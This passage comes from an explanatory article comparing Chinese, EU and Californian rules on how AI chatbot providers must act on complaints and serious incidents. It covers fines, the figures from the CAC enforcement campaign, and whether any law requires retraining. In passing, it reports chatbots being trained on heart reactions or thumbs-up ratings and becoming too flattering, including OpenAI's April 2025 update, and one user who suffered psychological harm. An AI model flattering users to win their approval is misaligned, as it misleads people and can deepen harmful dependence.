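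Article 10 requires providers to find and correct systematic errors promptly. It also forbids them to make addiction or the replacement of human contact a goal of the service. This ban addresses the choice of training objective, which caused trouble when Meta rewarded models for heart reactions and OpenAI rewarded them for thumbs-up ratings. A company could still reward engagement and say that dependence was never its goal.

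Article 21 requires providers to give users and the public an accessible complaint channel, state a deadline, and reply with the result. Brooks's brother, as a member of the public, could therefore have filed a complaint himself if ChatGPT had been such a service in China. At launch, and again when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, its provider must also assess how it handles complaints and serious risks and send the assessment to the provincial regulator. If a provider finds a major safety risk, Article 24 requires it to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service.

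Another rule makes retraining harder by barring providers from training on sensitive personal information from users' conversations without separate consent, unless other laws allow it. Conversations about a mental health crisis are often the best evidence of what a companion chatbot gets wrong, and they are likely to contain such information. A provider could presumably still read a complaint and write new training examples by hand, which protects the user's privacy but takes longer than training on the conversation.

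Fines are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000) for serious cases or refusal to correct a violation, and up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. An order to stop the service would cost a large company far more.

### What the enforcement figures count

The CAC launched a four-month campaign against the misuse of AI in April 2026. The campaign covers false information, harm to minors, and whether companies have registered their models and have adequate safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). In June the regulator opened a dedicated channel for public reports about AI, with a website and a hotline. GMTEight's *The Cyberspace Administration of China has opened a "Special Reporting Area* (2026) lists the channel's 14 categories, which include unsafe training data, weak filtering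 and impersonation. None specifically mentions flattery or emotional dependence, although a general category for violations by AI products might cover them.

By early July, authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, and removed over six million pieces of content, according to the regulator's own account, 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported 5.61 million removals and action against more than 49,000 accounts. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) describes the 5.61 million as the total since the campaign began. That can't be right if the first phase alone removed over six million, so the later figure probably covers only the second phase.

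The authorities were busy, but these numbers are little help in judging whether any model improved. Deleting a fake video from a social network doesn't stop a model from making another. Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reported that an earlier campaign dealt with just over 3,500 products between April and June 2025. The increase to 14,000 could be due to more violations, more inspectors or a broader definition of a violation.

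The regulator in Zhejiang province ordered targeted fixes to the models, including better judgment of meaning and frequent regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken something that worked before. Xinhua says the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie tightened their review of training data and output. 羊城派 adds that regulators pressed leading chatbot companies to get better at recognising and blocking content harmful to minors. Most of the measures the regulator describes at individual companies are filters, keyword blocks and data checks. Checking training data can improve the next model, but the published accounts include no before-and-after test of any chatbot.

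They also don't show how often public complaints led to a correction. In April 2026, before the AI channel opened, Chinese authorities and platforms handled 16.861 million reports about online content of all kinds, according to GMTEight's *In April of this year, a total of 16.861 million reports* (2026). There is no separate figure for AI. The CAC's reporting centre and local offices handled 940,000 of the reports, and platforms handled the rest, about 94%.

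In April 2026 the CAC summoned the operators of three ByteDance products, including Catbox, which lets people talk to AI characters. The case began with inspections rather than complaints. Jiang (2026) reports in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that inspectors had found inadequate labels on AI-generated content. The regulator ordered corrections and announced penalties without giving details, according to Reuters' *China’s cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026). A company can make this kind of correction by adding the missing labels, without changing how its AI characters treat people.

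### Does a report oblige anyone to change the model?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to correct high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in two situations. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't comply with the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, even if nobody has been harmed. A user's complaint could supply that reason. Article 73 covers serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident to a national authority, normally within 15 days, then investigate it and take corrective action. The investigation may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause until the provider has informed the authority. The Act doesn't specify retraining, which is sensible because many faults don't come from the model's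 training.

A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so in practice it is presumably delayed too.

Most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act, but Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models behind them. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026. Article 55 doesn't explicitly require developers to carry out the measures they report, although a separate duty to reduce systemic risks could require a change. A report of severe psychological harm like Brooks's might qualify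 as a serious incident, but an ordinary complaint about flattery wouldn't.

The duties in California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, have a much higher threshold. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by criteria such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The public can also report these incidents, but a report doesn't itself oblige the developer to change the model.

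SB 53 does more for employees. Large developers must give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. A similar channel could have helped the OpenAI staff who found the April 2025 update too flattering, but their concern would have fallen far below the law's threshold.

| Law | What triggers a duty to act | Must the company correct the fault? | Does the law name retraining? |
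|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 measures | The provider discovers illegal content | Yes | Yes, as one possible method |
| China's human-like chatbot rules | The provider finds a systematic error or major risk | Yes | No, not as the required remedy |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reason to think the system doesn't comply with the Act, or a serious incident | Yes, once the duties apply | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident | It must report possible corrections | No |
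| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The reporting duty doesn't require it | No |

China's rules therefore come closest to making a user's report lead to retraining, but only for faults the law recognises. The European and Californian reporting duties would not have required OpenAI to retrain ChatGPT because users found it too flattering. California must publish anonymised summaries of incident reports each year from 2027. Outsiders could learn from them how many serious incidents developers report, but not whether a particular model improved.
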